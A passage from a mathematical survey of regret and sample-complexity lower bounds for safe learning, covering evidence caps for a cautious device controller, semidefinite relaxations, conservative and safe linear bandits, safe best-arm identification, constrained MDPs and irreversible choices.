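The same inequality limits how much of the request the controller can meet. The squared requests add up to $w^2T$, while the squares of $u_t + v_t$ add up to at most $4d_0$. What remains unmet in round $t$ is $x_{t+1} - \rho x_t$, which can only be large if the state is large. This gives a gap of at least

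$$\frac{(w\sqrt T - 2\sqrt{d_0})^2}{(1+\rho)^2} - \lambda w^2 T,$$

which grows in proportion to $T$ if $\lambda < (1+\rho)^{-2}$. The oracle can meet every request through the first channel at a cost of $\lambda w^2$ per round.

The table shows both variants over 10,000 rounds, with $\rho = 0.5$, $w = U = \sigma = 1$, $d_0 = 2$ and $\eta = 10^{-8}$. The effort weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the first variant and 0.1 in the second.

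| | One-sided, linear margin | Signed, quadratic margin |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence cap | 2 nats | 4 nats |
| Oracle gap, at least | 29,983 | 3,197 |
| Regret, explicit form | 2,029 | 29 |
| Regret, exact form | 26,100 | 2,400 |

A controller can reach both caps. In the one-sided variant, it runs each channel alone at full command for two rounds. In the signed variant, it sets one channel to $+1$ and the other to $-1$ for two rounds. The commands cancel in the state, but their readings differ by 2, so each round supplies 2 nats.

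In both variants the cap is finite and the gap is linear, so every uniformly safe policy has linear regret. Saligrama's lower bound on the limiting regret per round is $\tfrac12 e^{-\beta} g$, where $\beta$ is the limiting cap and $g$ is the limiting gap per round. Under the same conditions, the exact inequality gives a lower bound of $g$. The linear regret depends on how the margin and sensor work, not on regulation as such, since *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator (2025)* proves regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for a constrained one-dimensional regulator.

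### A cross-loading of order $T^{-1/2}$

The evidence cap for the reserve regulator, whose reserve draws on the margin at an unknown rate $\gamma$ per unit, follows from the same argument as the one-sided variant. The second channel always draws on the margin at the full rate, and the reading has mean $v_t + \gamma u_t$. The command $v_t$ affects both environments equally, so the means differ by only $\gamma u_t$. Before commitment the $u_t$ add up to at most $d_0/\gamma$ and none exceeds $U$. Therefore

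$$\sum_{t<\tau} \gamma^2 u_t^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2 U\,\frac{d_0}{\gamma} \;=\; \gamma U d_0 ,$$

and dividing by $2\sigma^2$ gives the cap.

With the numbers from the one-sided example, the cap is $\gamma$ nats and the gap is about $3T - 16/\gamma$. In the explicit form of the bound, the evidence reduces the guaranteed loss by about $1.5\gamma T$, and the reserve that a cautious controller can use reduces it by $8/\gamma$. These two reductions are of the same size when $\gamma$ is of order $T^{-1/2}$, which explains the exponent. Over 10,000 rounds with $\gamma = 0.01$, the exact form gives regret of at least 28,370, compared with 26,100 when the controller only had to find out which channel draws on the margin.

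### Finding the cap by computer

In larger systems, a computer can search for the cap. Saligrama gives a method for systems that meet three conditions. First, the readings are normally distributed, and their means depend only on the actions and the unknown parameters, and linearly on the parameters. Second, whether the actions remain safe in both environments depends only on the actions, not on the noise. Third, every sequence of actions that can occur before commitment can be extended to a full run without commitment, and a safe policy can play any such run by fixing its actions in advance.

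Under these conditions, feedback and randomisation add nothing to the maximum evidence. The evidence in a run depends on its actions and not on what the readings turn out to be, so a controller can simply play the most informative sequence from a script. The precommitment information is

$$I_{\text{pre}}(T) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\max_{\mathbf u}\,\Phi(\mathbf u),$$

where $\mathbf u$ lists the commands for all rounds and $\Phi(\mathbf u)$ is the sum of the squared differences between the mean readings under target and alternative. The maximum covers all sequences that avoid commitment and stay safe.

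The conditions exclude many systems. For example, if a worn device cooled at random and the controller could see its temperature, the controller could probe harder after the device happened to cool more than usual. A fixed script cannot do that, so the formula would no longer give the maximum.

If the mean readings are linear in the commands, then $\Phi(\mathbf u) = \mathbf u^\top M \mathbf u$ for some matrix $M$. The safety limits often have the same form, $\mathbf u^\top Q_j \mathbf u \le b_j$, with a matrix $Q_j$ and an allowance $b_j$ for each limit. Maximising $\Phi$ under such limits is a quadratic program.

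Engineers solve similar optimization problems when they design test signals. In *Input Design for Model Discrimination and Fault Detection via Convex Relaxation*, Cheong and Manchester (2013) looked for the signal that best distinguishes a healthy wind-turbine blade actuator from one that has lost hydraulic pressure. Their signal, 100 samples taken over one second, identified the right condition with high probability in simulations, while an ordinary step signal could not distinguish the two. A lower bound therefore has to cover the best signal rather than rest on the evidence from one convenient signal.

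With a single safety limit $\mathbf u^\top K\mathbf u \le b$, the maximum evidence is exactly $b/(2\sigma^2)$ times the largest ratio of $\mathbf u^\top M\mathbf u$ to $\mathbf u^\top K\mathbf u$, which a standard eigenvalue calculation gives. For example, suppose the squared difference in each round is $(u+v)^2$ and the round uses $u^2 + 4v^2$ of a margin of 2. With unit noise, the first channel alone yields 1 nat. The best mixture uses four units of the first channel for every unit of the second and yields 1.25 nats. If some combination of commands affects the readings but uses no margin, the evidence has no limit.

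With several limits, the program is hard to solve exactly, but it has a semidefinite dual that gives an upper bound. *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming (2017)* traces this kind of dual to work by Shor and others in the 1980s. We choose a price $\lambda_j \ge 0$ for each limit, such that $\sum_j \lambda_j Q_j - M$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that its quadratic form is never negative. Then every permitted sequence satisfies

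$$\mathbf u^\top M \mathbf u \;\le\; \sum_j \lambda_j\,\mathbf u^\top Q_j\mathbf u \;\le\; \sum_j \lambda_j b_j ,$$

so the precommitment information is at most $\sum_j \lambda_j b_j/(2\sigma^2)$. A solver looks for the prices with the smallest total, but any prices that meet the condition prove a valid cap, even if the solver stopped early.

The signed regulator shows how short such a certificate can be. If we require hard safety, the squares of each channel's commands may add up to at most $d_0$. A price of 2 for each limit works because

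$$2u^2 + 2v^2 - (u-v)^2 = (u+v)^2 \ge 0 .$$

The total is $4d_0$, which gives the cap of $2d_0/\sigma^2$ found above. The same two dual variables work for every horizon. A result about long runs requires this, because solving the dual for 1,000 rounds doesn't establish a bound for 2,000. If suitable dual variables exist for every horizon and their totals stay below some constant $\Lambda$, the precommitment information never exceeds $\Lambda/(2\sigma^2)$.

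### What a growing bound does not prove

The dual gives only an upper bound on the evidence, so the true maximum may have stopped growing even if the computed bound keeps rising with the horizon. A rising bound therefore does not show that a controller could gather as much evidence as it needs by running longer. Cheong and Manchester call the results of such relaxations "optimistic" because they overstate how well a signal can separate the models. Overestimating the evidence weakens a regret bound but does not invalidate it.

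How large the overestimate can be depends on the safety limits:

- With one quadratic limit, there is no overestimate.
- With only a limit on the size of each command, the true maximum is at least $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the bound. Manchester (2010), in *Input Design for System Identification via Convex Relaxation*, extends this guarantee to measures of information about several parameters. The underlying theorem is due to Yurii Nesterov, and *How to Look Inside the Black Box (2026)*, a survey of his work, describes the constant as sharp.
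- With $m$ quadratic limits centred on zero, the guaranteed factor grows with the logarithm of $m$. *Robust affine control of linear stochastic systems (2018)* gives it as $2\log m + 2\sqrt{\log m} + 1$.
- With limits that are not centred on zero, which can arise when the system starts away from its set point, the guarantee is weaker still. Hsia, Wang and Xu (2014), in *An Improved Analysis of Semidefinite Approximation Bound for Nonconvex Nonhomogeneous Quadratic Optimization*, prove a factor that grows roughly as $\sqrt m$. For 1,000 limits and at least as many commands, it is at least 44.

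If only the size of each command is limited, unbounded growth of the dual's optimal value proves that the evidence grows. But many systems have a separate safety limit in every round, so $m$ is of order $T$. With $m = T$ and centred limits, the guarantee allows an overestimate by a factor of 20 at 1,000 rounds and 36 at a million. A bound that grows as $\log T$ therefore does not prove that the true maximum grows. This growth rate matters most because a controller needs about $2\log T$ nats to commit under the usual risk rule.

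Even if the evidence grows without limit, the controller may be unable to use it. A pilot might learn from fuel readings that a distant airport had been within range, but only after burning too much fuel to get there. To prove that learning is possible, one must show a single safe policy that collects the evidence and then reaches the better way of operating.

Having many candidates loosens the bound further. Saligrama shows that the mutual information is at most the average of the pairwise caps over all ordered pairs, with a candidate paired with itself counted as zero. For the eight locations and 36 looks, this gives 98 nats, much looser than the 25 nats from the sensing-window bound.

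### Headroom that refills

Small design changes can remove the cap by breaking one of the lemma's conditions. Suppose the device recovers 0.01 units of headroom per round, up to its original 2. A worn device can then withstand a command of 0.1 in every round. Over $T$ rounds the controller can use $2 + 0.01T$ units, so the available evidence is $1 + 0.005T$ nats once the run is long enough that headroom is the limiting factor.

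Commitment requires $2\log T$ of evidence, and the available evidence first exceeds that amount near $T = 3{,}000$. The last column below shows how long, on average, a controller must wait before switching to full command on a healthy device if it collects evidence as fast as it safely can.

| Rounds | Evidence available (nats) | Evidence needed (nats) | Rounds before switching |
|---|---|---|---|
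| 1,000 | 6 | 13.8 | out of reach |
| 3,000 | 16 | 16.0 | about the whole run |
| 10,000 | 51 | 18.4 | 3,480 |
| 100,000 | 501 | 23.0 | 4,410 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,001 | 27.6 | 5,330 |

The waiting time grows only as $\log T$, so its share of the run falls from about a third at 10,000 rounds to half a per cent at a million. Over 10,000 rounds, such a controller earns about 6,900 units on a healthy device, compared with 1,010 for permanent caution. (Permanent caution earned 141 without the refill, so the refill helps the cautious plan too.)

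The lower bound is still informative for short runs. At 1,000 rounds, with 6 nats of evidence and an allowance of $10^{-6}$, the controller fails to commit on at least 51% of healthy devices. A slower refill of 0.001 units per round delays the point at which the available evidence overtakes $2\log T$ to about 40,000 rounds.

### A sensor that reads the headroom

The other change replaces only the sensor, so the device still has no refill. The new sensor measures the remaining headroom instead of responding to the current command, again with noise of standard deviation 1.

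The controller runs one round at full command and then idles. A healthy device still has 2 units of headroom and a worn one has 1. This difference persists, so each later reading supplies half a nat without using more headroom. The lemma fails because evidence now arrives in rounds where $S_t$ is zero. After about 28 idle readings, the controller has the 13.8 nats it needs for a 1,000-round run. It gives up about 30 units of reward on a healthy device, while the original sensor forces a loss of at least 864.

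However, a small probe requires many idle readings. A probe of size $u$ leaves a difference of $u^2$ in headroom, so each idle reading provides $u^4/2$ nats. Halving the probe makes the wait sixteen times as long, and after a single probe at a tenth of full command, the controller would need about 276,000 readings. The calculation assumes that the noise is independent from round to round and that the controller knows the initial headroom. If the sensor had a constant unknown offset, the controller would need readings from before the probe for comparison, and an offset that drifted over time could look like wear.

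## Lower bounds for bandits and Markov decision processes with safety constraints

Most research on safe bandits and safe reinforcement learning concerns learners that can recover the safety margin they use, or that never use any up. Such a learner has a safe action it can repeat in every round, and it can keep gathering evidence for as long as the run lasts. The lower bounds are less severe than for the device: safety slows learning or adds a loss. The size of this effect depends on the definition of "safe", which differs considerably across the main settings.

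| Setting | What has to be safe | Does a bad round on the way count? |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative bandits | The total reward so far | Only if it pulls the total below a floor |
| Safe linear bandits | The action in each round | Yes, and good rounds cannot offset it |
| Best-arm identification, safe trials | Every trial | Yes |
| Best-arm identification, safe answer | The option named at the end | No |
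| Constrained Markov decision processes with a simulator | The policy returned at the end, on average over its runs | No |

### A floor under the total reward

A company has a website that earns steady money. It would like to test other designs, but it cannot afford to fall more than 10% behind what the old design would have earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, model this as a bandit with a default arm, whose mean reward $\mu_0$ may be known, and $K$ other arms with unknown means between 0 and 1. If $I_s$ is the arm pulled in round $s$, the learner must satisfy

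$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\varphi)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad\text{for every } t \le n,$$

where $\varphi$ is the fraction it may give up and $n$ is the number of rounds. The best arm always meets this requirement, so regret against the best arm is also regret against the safe oracle.

Every pull of the default arm adds $\varphi\mu_0$ to a budget that the learner can use to try arms that may perform badly. This works because a bad pull reduces the budget by at most 1. If a single pull could reduce it by an unlimited amount, no budget built up in advance would be enough.

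The naive algorithm, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, pulls the default arm until the budget covers the worst-case regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm, and then starts that algorithm. Ordinary regret is of order $\sqrt{Kn}$, so the waiting phase takes about $\sqrt{Kn}/(\varphi\mu_0)$ rounds. The worst-case regret of BudgetFirst is of the same order as this waiting time, which is larger than ordinary regret by a factor of $1/(\varphi\mu_0)$.

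Their better algorithm, Conservative UCB, does not wait. In each round it finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, then works out a pessimistic estimate of what the budget would be after pulling it. If the estimate is not negative, it pulls that arm. Otherwise it pulls the default. With high probability it never breaks the floor, and its regret is of order

$$\sqrt{Kn} + \frac{K}{\varphi\mu_0}$$

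up to logarithmic factors. Safety now adds a term instead of multiplying. With 4 alternatives, 10,000 rounds, $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and $\varphi = 0.1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, BudgetFirst waits for 4,000 rounds, while the extra term for Conservative UCB is 80. The extra cost is smaller still when the default arm is close to the best one, since the rounds spent rebuilding the budget then lose little.

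Wu and colleagues prove that the additive term is unavoidable. Suppose an algorithm keeps its expected total reward after $n$ rounds at or above $(1-\varphi)\mu_0 n$, whatever the means of the other arms. Then for some choice of those means,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \;\ge\; \max\left\{\frac{K}{(16e+8)\,\varphi\mu_0},\; \frac{\sqrt{Kn}}{\sqrt{16e+8}}\right\}.$$

The number $16e+8$ is about 51.5. The theorem also requires $\mu_0$ and $1-\mu_0$ to be at least $\sqrt{K/n}$ times the larger of $1/(2\sqrt\varphi)$ and $\sqrt{e+1/2}$.

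The proof compares a base environment with each of $K$ others. In the base environment, every alternative arm is worse than the default by $\Delta$. In environment $i$, arm $i$ is better than the default by $\Delta$ and nothing else changes. Each pull of arm $i$ gives $2\Delta^2$ nats of information about which of the two environments is the true one. An algorithm with low regret in both environments must pull arm $i$ often in environment $i$ and seldom in the base environment. By the lemma of Kaufmann and colleagues, it therefore needs at least $1/(4\Delta^2)$ pulls of arm $i$ on average in the base environment. Each of these pulls adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the expected regret over all $K$ arms is at least $K/(4\Delta)$.

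The floor allows a total loss of $\varphi\mu_0 n$ in the base environment. Setting this equal to the loss from checking the arms for an improvement of $\Delta$ gives $\Delta = K/(4\varphi\mu_0 n)$, and the learner cannot check for improvements this small without violating the floor. If one of the arms is better by $\Delta$, the learner usually fails to find it and loses about $\Delta$ in each of $n$ rounds, for a total of $K/(4\varphi\mu_0)$, which is the first term of the theorem up to a constant. The second term comes from the same environments with a larger $\Delta$ and is the usual bound for bandits without a floor.

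In the example with 4 alternatives and 10,000 rounds, the ordinary term is 28 units. The safety term is 1.6 units at $\varphi = 10\%$, 16 at 1% and 155 at 0.1%, and it exceeds the ordinary term only when $\varphi$ is below about 0.56%. This part of the bound is therefore not useful to a company that can spare a tenth of its revenue.

The proof uses the floor only in the last round. Enforcing the floor in every round raises the worst-case regret by at most a logarithmic factor, since Conservative UCB satisfies this stronger constraint. In simulations, though, an algorithm that had to meet the floor only at the end did considerably better, because it could explore heavily at the start.

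### An unknown limit in every round

A minimum total reward poorly models the safety requirement in a drug trial, because good results for one patient do not make up for harming another. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) studies a constraint that applies to each round separately. In each round, the learner picks a vector $x_t$, such as the doses of several drugs. The expected reward and the side effects are unknown linear functions of $x_t$, and each side effect must stay below a known level. The learner gets a noisy measurement of the reward and each side effect in every round.

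They add up how far each round's reward falls short of the best safe action's and, separately, how far each round exceeds the limit it violates most. Negative values count as zero in both sums, so a very cautious round cannot cancel a dangerous one.

A learner that knows the limits can achieve regret of order $\log^2 T$ on easy problems. The set of safe actions is then a polytope with finitely many corners, the best action is one of them, and on an easy problem every other corner is clearly worse. Chen and colleagues prove that when the limits are unknown, no algorithm can guarantee that regret and total violation are both of this order, even if every wrong corner is either clearly worse or clearly unsafe. For every algorithm there is a problem in which each wrong corner is at least 1/8 worse than the best action or exceeds a limit by at least 1/8, yet the expected regret or the expected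 total violation is of order $\sqrt T$.

The construction needs only one drug, with a dose $x$ between 0 and 1 and a reward of $x$. The side effect is $gx$ and may not exceed 1/4, where $g$ is either $(1+\kappa)/2$ or $(1-\kappa)/2$. The largest safe dose is $\frac{1}{2(1+\kappa)}$ in the first case and $\frac{1}{2(1-\kappa)}$ in the second. With $\kappa = 0.01$, these are 0.495 and 0.505. In both cases, a dose of 0 is far below the largest safe dose and a dose of 1 is far above it.

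The mean readings in the two environments differ by $\kappa x$, so one round supplies at most $\kappa^2/2$ nats and the whole run at most $T\kappa^2/2$. Now take the dose halfway between the two optima. In the first environment, any dose at or above it exceeds the limit by at least $\kappa/4$. In the second, any dose below it loses at least $\kappa/2$. A learner that cannot tell the environments apart must make one of these mistakes in at least half the rounds. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt T$ the run supplies half a nat, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives

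$$\max\{\text{expected regret},\ \text{expected violation}\} \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt T}{32\sqrt e}.$$

That is 1.9 units over 10,000 rounds. (Pinsker's inequality gives 3.1.)

A strictly safe learner loses much more, as the binary theorem from the section on unavoidable loss shows. We take $\kappa = 0.05$, 10,000 rounds and an allowed probability of $10^{-8}$ of ever exceeding the limit. The largest safe doses in the two cases are 0.476 and 0.526, so the oracle gap is 501 units. Doses up to 0.476 supply only 2.8 nats of evidence over the whole run. The learner therefore stays at or below 0.476 in at least 82% of runs and loses at least 411 units on average. With an allowed probability of $T^{-2}$, the same calculation gives a loss of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, which grows at about the same rate as the regret of the cautious driver approaching the wall.

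The loss arises because the learner must locate a point on a continuous scale. Chen and colleagues show that if the learner must choose from a finite list of actions, regret and violations can both stay at order $\log^2 T$, because the learner needs to locate the edge of the safe region only as precisely as the spacing of the actions requires.

### What a small violation buys

The earlier example of a learner with regret of order $\log^2 T$ and violations of order $\sqrt T$ used an algorithm called DOSLB. In each round, DOSLB considers every action that could still be safe given the data and plays the one with the highest plausible reward, so it is optimistic about both reward and safety. If it plays an action that is far over a limit, its estimate of that action's safety must have been very uncertain. The resulting observation greatly reduces this uncertainty, so the algorithm rarely repeats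 the mistake.

DOSLB achieves these rates with high probability under a mild condition on the geometry of the problem, so it incurs the unavoidable $\sqrt T$ entirely in violations. Most of these violations are tiny, and if we ignore any excess below a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$, the total violation falls to order $\log^2 T$, with a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The algorithm does not need $\varepsilon$ as an input.

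In simulations over 10,000 rounds, Chen and colleagues compared DOSLB with Safe-LTS, a strictly safe method. Safe-LTS never exceeded the safety limit of 0.5, but it lost over 7,000 units of reward on average and was still choosing actions well inside the safe region at the end. DOSLB lost almost no reward but exceeded the limit by a net average of about 0.08 per round.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit. An excess of 0.08 in a mild side effect may hardly matter to a patient, and engineers often build in a safety factor that would absorb it. But DOSLB is useless when exceeding the limit causes an accident, because it is designed in a way that exceeds the limit in most rounds. It would violate uniform chance safety almost immediately.

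### The size of the known safe region

A strictly safe learner needs a safe action to start from, so the usual methods assume that one is known and that every action within distance $M$ of it is also safe. Their regret is at most of order $\sqrt T/M$. Chen and colleagues credit Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and co-authors (2021) with proving that an inverse dependence on $M$ is necessary.

A two-armed example shows where such a dependence comes from. In the setting of Pacchiano and co-authors, the learner chooses a probability distribution over arms in each round, and the expected side effect under that distribution must stay within the limit. The familiar arm has reward 0 and a side effect known to be $\zeta$ below the limit, so $\zeta$ is the slack. The new arm has reward 1, and its side effect is exactly at the limit in the target and $\zeta$ above it in the alternative.

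In the target the learner may use the new arm all the time. In the alternative it may give the new arm a share of at most one half, because the familiar arm's slack then just offsets the excess. So a share above one half is the commitment. Each pull of the new arm supplies $\zeta^2/2$ nats, and a learner that commits in nearly every run of the target needs about $\log(1/\alpha)$ nats first, where $\alpha$ is the commitment allowance. That takes about $2\log(1/\alpha)/\zeta^2$ pulls of the new arm. Until then it gives at least as many rounds to the familiar arm, on average, and each of those costs 1 unit. The loss is therefore at least about

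$$\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{\zeta^2}.$$

With $\zeta = 0.2$ and $\alpha = T^{-2}$, this is 921 units over 10,000 rounds and 1,382 over a million. The amount is substantial, but it grows only as $\log T$, so its share of the total falls from 9% to 0.14%. Halving the slack quadruples the amount.

### Identifying the best option

In best-arm identification, the learner tries to find the best option in as few trials as possible, regardless of the reward earned along the way. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) considers $d$ drugs, each with an unknown effect and an unknown toxicity that both grow in proportion to the dose. In each trial, the learner picks a drug and a dose and gets a noisy reading of effect and toxicity. The toxicity must not exceed a limit $c$ in any trial. The best drug is the one with the largest effect at its highest safe dose.

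Let $\rho_i$ be the effect of drug $i$ per unit of toxicity. At its highest safe dose the toxicity is $c$, so its effect there is $c\rho_i$, and drug $i$ falls short of the best drug by $\Delta_i = c(\rho_\star - \rho_i)$. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and nothing but toxicity limits the dose, a learner that names the right drug with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \;\ge\; \frac23\,\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\sum_{i\ne\star}\frac{1+\rho_\star^2+\rho_i^2}{\Delta_i^2}$$

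trials on average.

The 1 in the numerator accounts for the trials needed to learn the rewards, which an ordinary bandit also requires. The other two terms account for the trials needed to learn where the safety threshold lies. The terms come from different alternatives in the proof. Drug $i$ could be the best because it is more effective than it seems, and ruling that out takes a number of trials proportional to $1/\Delta_i^2$. It could also be the best because it is less toxic than it seems, so patients could safely take more of it. In that case the toxicity readings at the highest safe dose differ by only $\Delta_i/\rho_\star$, and ruling it out takes $\rho_\star^2$ times as many trials.

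For example, suppose the toxicity limit is 1, the best drug has 3 units of effect per unit of toxicity, and its only rival has 2.5. With $\delta = 0.01$, ruling out that the rival is effective enough to be the best drug takes at least 30 trials of it, and ruling out that its toxicity is low enough takes at least 269. The formula gives 162 because the proof averages three bounds instead of taking the largest. Ruling out lower toxicity takes more trials whenever a unit of toxicity brings more than a unit of effect, because a small error about toxicity then becomes a large error about the effect at the highest safe dose.

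Wang and colleagues prove the bound for a stronger learner, one that may use any safe dose from the first trial without having to establish that it is safe, so none of the trials in the bound are due to the need to behave safely while learning. Their algorithm starts from a low dose that it knows to be safe and raises it only when it can infer from the readings that a higher dose is safe. Yet it needs the same number of trials, up to constants, logarithms and terms that do not depend on the gaps. Working up to the right dose takes few trials because, while the dose is far below the threshold, a fixed number of readings is enough to double it.

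This relies on toxicity being linear in the dose. If the learner knows only that toxicity rises with the dose and does not rise too steeply, trials within the limit may never show whether a much larger and more effective dose is also safe. Toxicity could level off just above the highest dose tried so far, and to rule this out the learner has to try a dose slightly over the limit. Wang and colleagues therefore let the learner exceed the limit by a small amount $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$, and the number of trials in their guarantee grows as $1/\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}^2$.

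### Proving that an answer is right

*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that trials be safe. The learner can measure any option, safe or unsafe, and only has to name the best safe one at the end, so the remaining difficulty is gathering enough information.

To reject a wrong candidate $z$, the learner can show either that it is unsafe or that it is worse than the best safe option $z_\star$. It must also show that $z_\star$ is safe. Let $u(z)$ be the amount by which $z$ exceeds the limit, $\Delta(z)$ the amount by which its value falls short of that of $z_\star$, and $m$ the safety margin of $z_\star$. Let $\lambda$ describe how the learner divides its measurements, and let $V_\lambda(z)$ be the variance of its estimate for $z$, multiplied by the number of measurements. For one safety constraint and normal noise, every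 learner that is right with probability at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}{\log\frac{1}{2.4\delta}} \;\ge\; \min_\lambda\,\max\left\{\max_{z\ne z_\star}\min\left\{\frac{V_\lambda(z)}{u(z)^2},\,\frac{V_\lambda(z-z_\star)}{\Delta(z)^2}\right\},\;\frac{V_\lambda(z_\star)}{m^2}\right\}.$$

A ratio counts as infinite if the corresponding proof is impossible, for instance if the learner would have to show that a safe $z$ is unsafe.

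Suppose a learner measures each of three options separately. The first has the highest value and is 0.5 inside the safety limit. The second is only 0.01 worse in value but exceeds the limit by 0.5, while the third is 0.5 worse and exceeds the limit by only 0.01. With $\delta = 0.01$, the lower bound is 75 measurements, with 40% on the first option, 20% on the second and 40% on the third. The learner rejects the second option as unsafe and the third for its lower value. Rejecting the second for its value instead would take about 149,000 measurements.

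The minimum in the formula assumes that the learner knows which proof is easier. A real learner has to find out, and could spend a long time trying to show that the third option is unsafe. Camilleri and colleagues therefore call the result a verification bound, meaning that it counts the measurements needed to confirm a given answer. Their own algorithm needs more measurements than this in general. They conjecture that the bound is too low, and suggest a different proof technique that could account for the search.

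In the worst case over all problems, safety constraints barely increase the number of measurements needed by a learner that can measure every candidate directly. Such a learner can find a candidate that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and exceeds no safety limit by more than $\varepsilon$. This takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ measurements, times a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the dimension. The number of constraints affects only the logarithmic factor.

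### Markov decision processes and the Slater constant

In a Markov decision process, actions also change the state of the system and so affect what later actions can achieve. A constrained Markov decision process has a second running total besides reward, such as energy saved or damage avoided, whose expected value must reach a given level. The *Slater constant* $\zeta$ is the margin by which the safest policy, the one that maximises this expected value, exceeds the required level. It is named after Slater's condition in optimisation theory, which requires $\zeta > 0$.

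Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study a learner with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. Nothing it tries in the simulator does any harm. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. The learner has to return a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the policy may also miss the required level by up to $\varepsilon$, the number of samples needed is of order

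$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms, the same as with no constraint at all. If the policy must meet the level exactly, upper and lower bounds both become

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\,\zeta^2}.$$

The extra factor is $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 for a slack of 10, and 10,000 for a slack of 1.

The second formula reflects how precisely the learner must know the second total. Suppose its estimate may be off by $\nu$. To be certain of meeting the required level, the learner mixes its preferred policy with the safest one, giving the safest one a share of about $\nu/\zeta$. Since total reward can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, this may reduce the reward by up to $\nu/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. Keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ requires $\nu = \varepsilon\zeta(1-\gamma)$, and substituting this value for $\varepsilon$ in the first formula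 gives the second.

The two arms from the safe-region example show why a lower bound must also depend on $\zeta$. Suppose the new arm now exceeds the limit by $\zeta$ in one environment and by $(1+8\varepsilon)\zeta$ in the other. Its largest safe share is one half in the first and $1/(2+8\varepsilon)$ in the second. For $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, these shares differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so no single answer is both safe in the second environment and nearly optimal in the first. The learner must therefore distinguish the two environments, but each sample of the new arm provides only $32\varepsilon^2\zeta^2$ nats of information. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and an error probability of 1%, it needs at least 1,407 samples on average when the slack $\zeta$ is 0.2, and 140,700 when it is 0.02.

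This difficulty disappears if the answer may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. In the second environment, a share of one half exceeds the limit by $4\varepsilon\zeta$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ when $\zeta \le 1/4$, so the learner can return that share without taking any samples.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) extends the analysis to systems that run forever without discounting. It replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$ with two quantities, one measuring how much the starting state can matter in the long run and the other how long the system takes to settle down. Requiring the constraints to hold strictly again multiplies the paper's upper bound by $1/\zeta^2$.

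### Slack that shrinks as the run gets longer

In almost all of these settings, the learner has a safe option that lets it keep gathering evidence. Playing the default arm refills the budget, a dose below the limit still produces readings, and a familiar arm with slack in the constraint allows some use of a new one. A simulator supplies evidence at no risk. The safety constraint therefore affects how hard each nat of information is to obtain, but not how many nats the learner can collect, and it worsens either the rate or the constant in the bound. The exception is the drug whose toxicity follows an unknown curve, because the learner cannot answer the question from trials within the limit.

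All of this assumes that the slack stays fixed as the run gets longer. In a conservative bandit with $\mu_0 = 1/2$, let the fraction the company may give up be $\varphi = K/n$. The budget for the whole run is then $K/2$ units regardless of the number of rounds, much like the device's headroom. The theorem of Wu and colleagues then gives a regret of at least $n/26$, so regret grows at least linearly with the number of rounds.

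The same happens with the two arms when the new one is either at the limit or $\zeta$ above it. Before the learner commits, the new arm's share is at most one half, so $T$ rounds provide at most $\zeta^2T/4$ nats of evidence. With a slack of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, this is 100 nats, over five times what the learner needs at an allowance of $10^{-8}$. With a slack of 0.02, it is only 1 nat, so the learner fails to commit in at least 93% of runs, as on the device, and loses at least 4,660 of the 5,000 units it could gain by committing.

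## When a single mistake cannot be repaired

The device controller gets at most 1 nat of evidence before it commits to an action. Some learners get none, because they can find out whether an action is dangerous only by taking it, which is too late if the harm is permanent.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a learner must choose between two doors that look the same, with no earlier data about either. Behind one it earns a high reward forever, and behind the other a low reward forever. It cannot go back after choosing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

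In one environment, heaven is on the left and hell is on the right. In a second, they are swapped. A learner that goes left with probability $p$ is wrong with probability $1-p$ in the first and $p$ in the second, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. If the reward is $M$ in heaven and $-M$ in hell, the learner's expected regret in that environment is at least $M$. If $M$ has no upper limit, no algorithm can guarantee a finite bound on expected regret.

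A learner that may also stay outside can always avoid hell by doing so, but then it never reaches heaven. Each door leads to hell in one of the two environments, so under uniform chance safety the learner may use each door with probability at most $\eta$. It therefore stays outside with probability at least $1-2\eta$ in both environments.

### A learner that may abstain

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a learner that already has a policy for its task, such as a surgical robot trained on routine operations. The policy works in familiar situations but may do anything in unfamiliar ones. In each round the learner sees an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers describing the situation. The input's distance from the origin, $\|x_t\|$, measures how unfamiliar the situation is.

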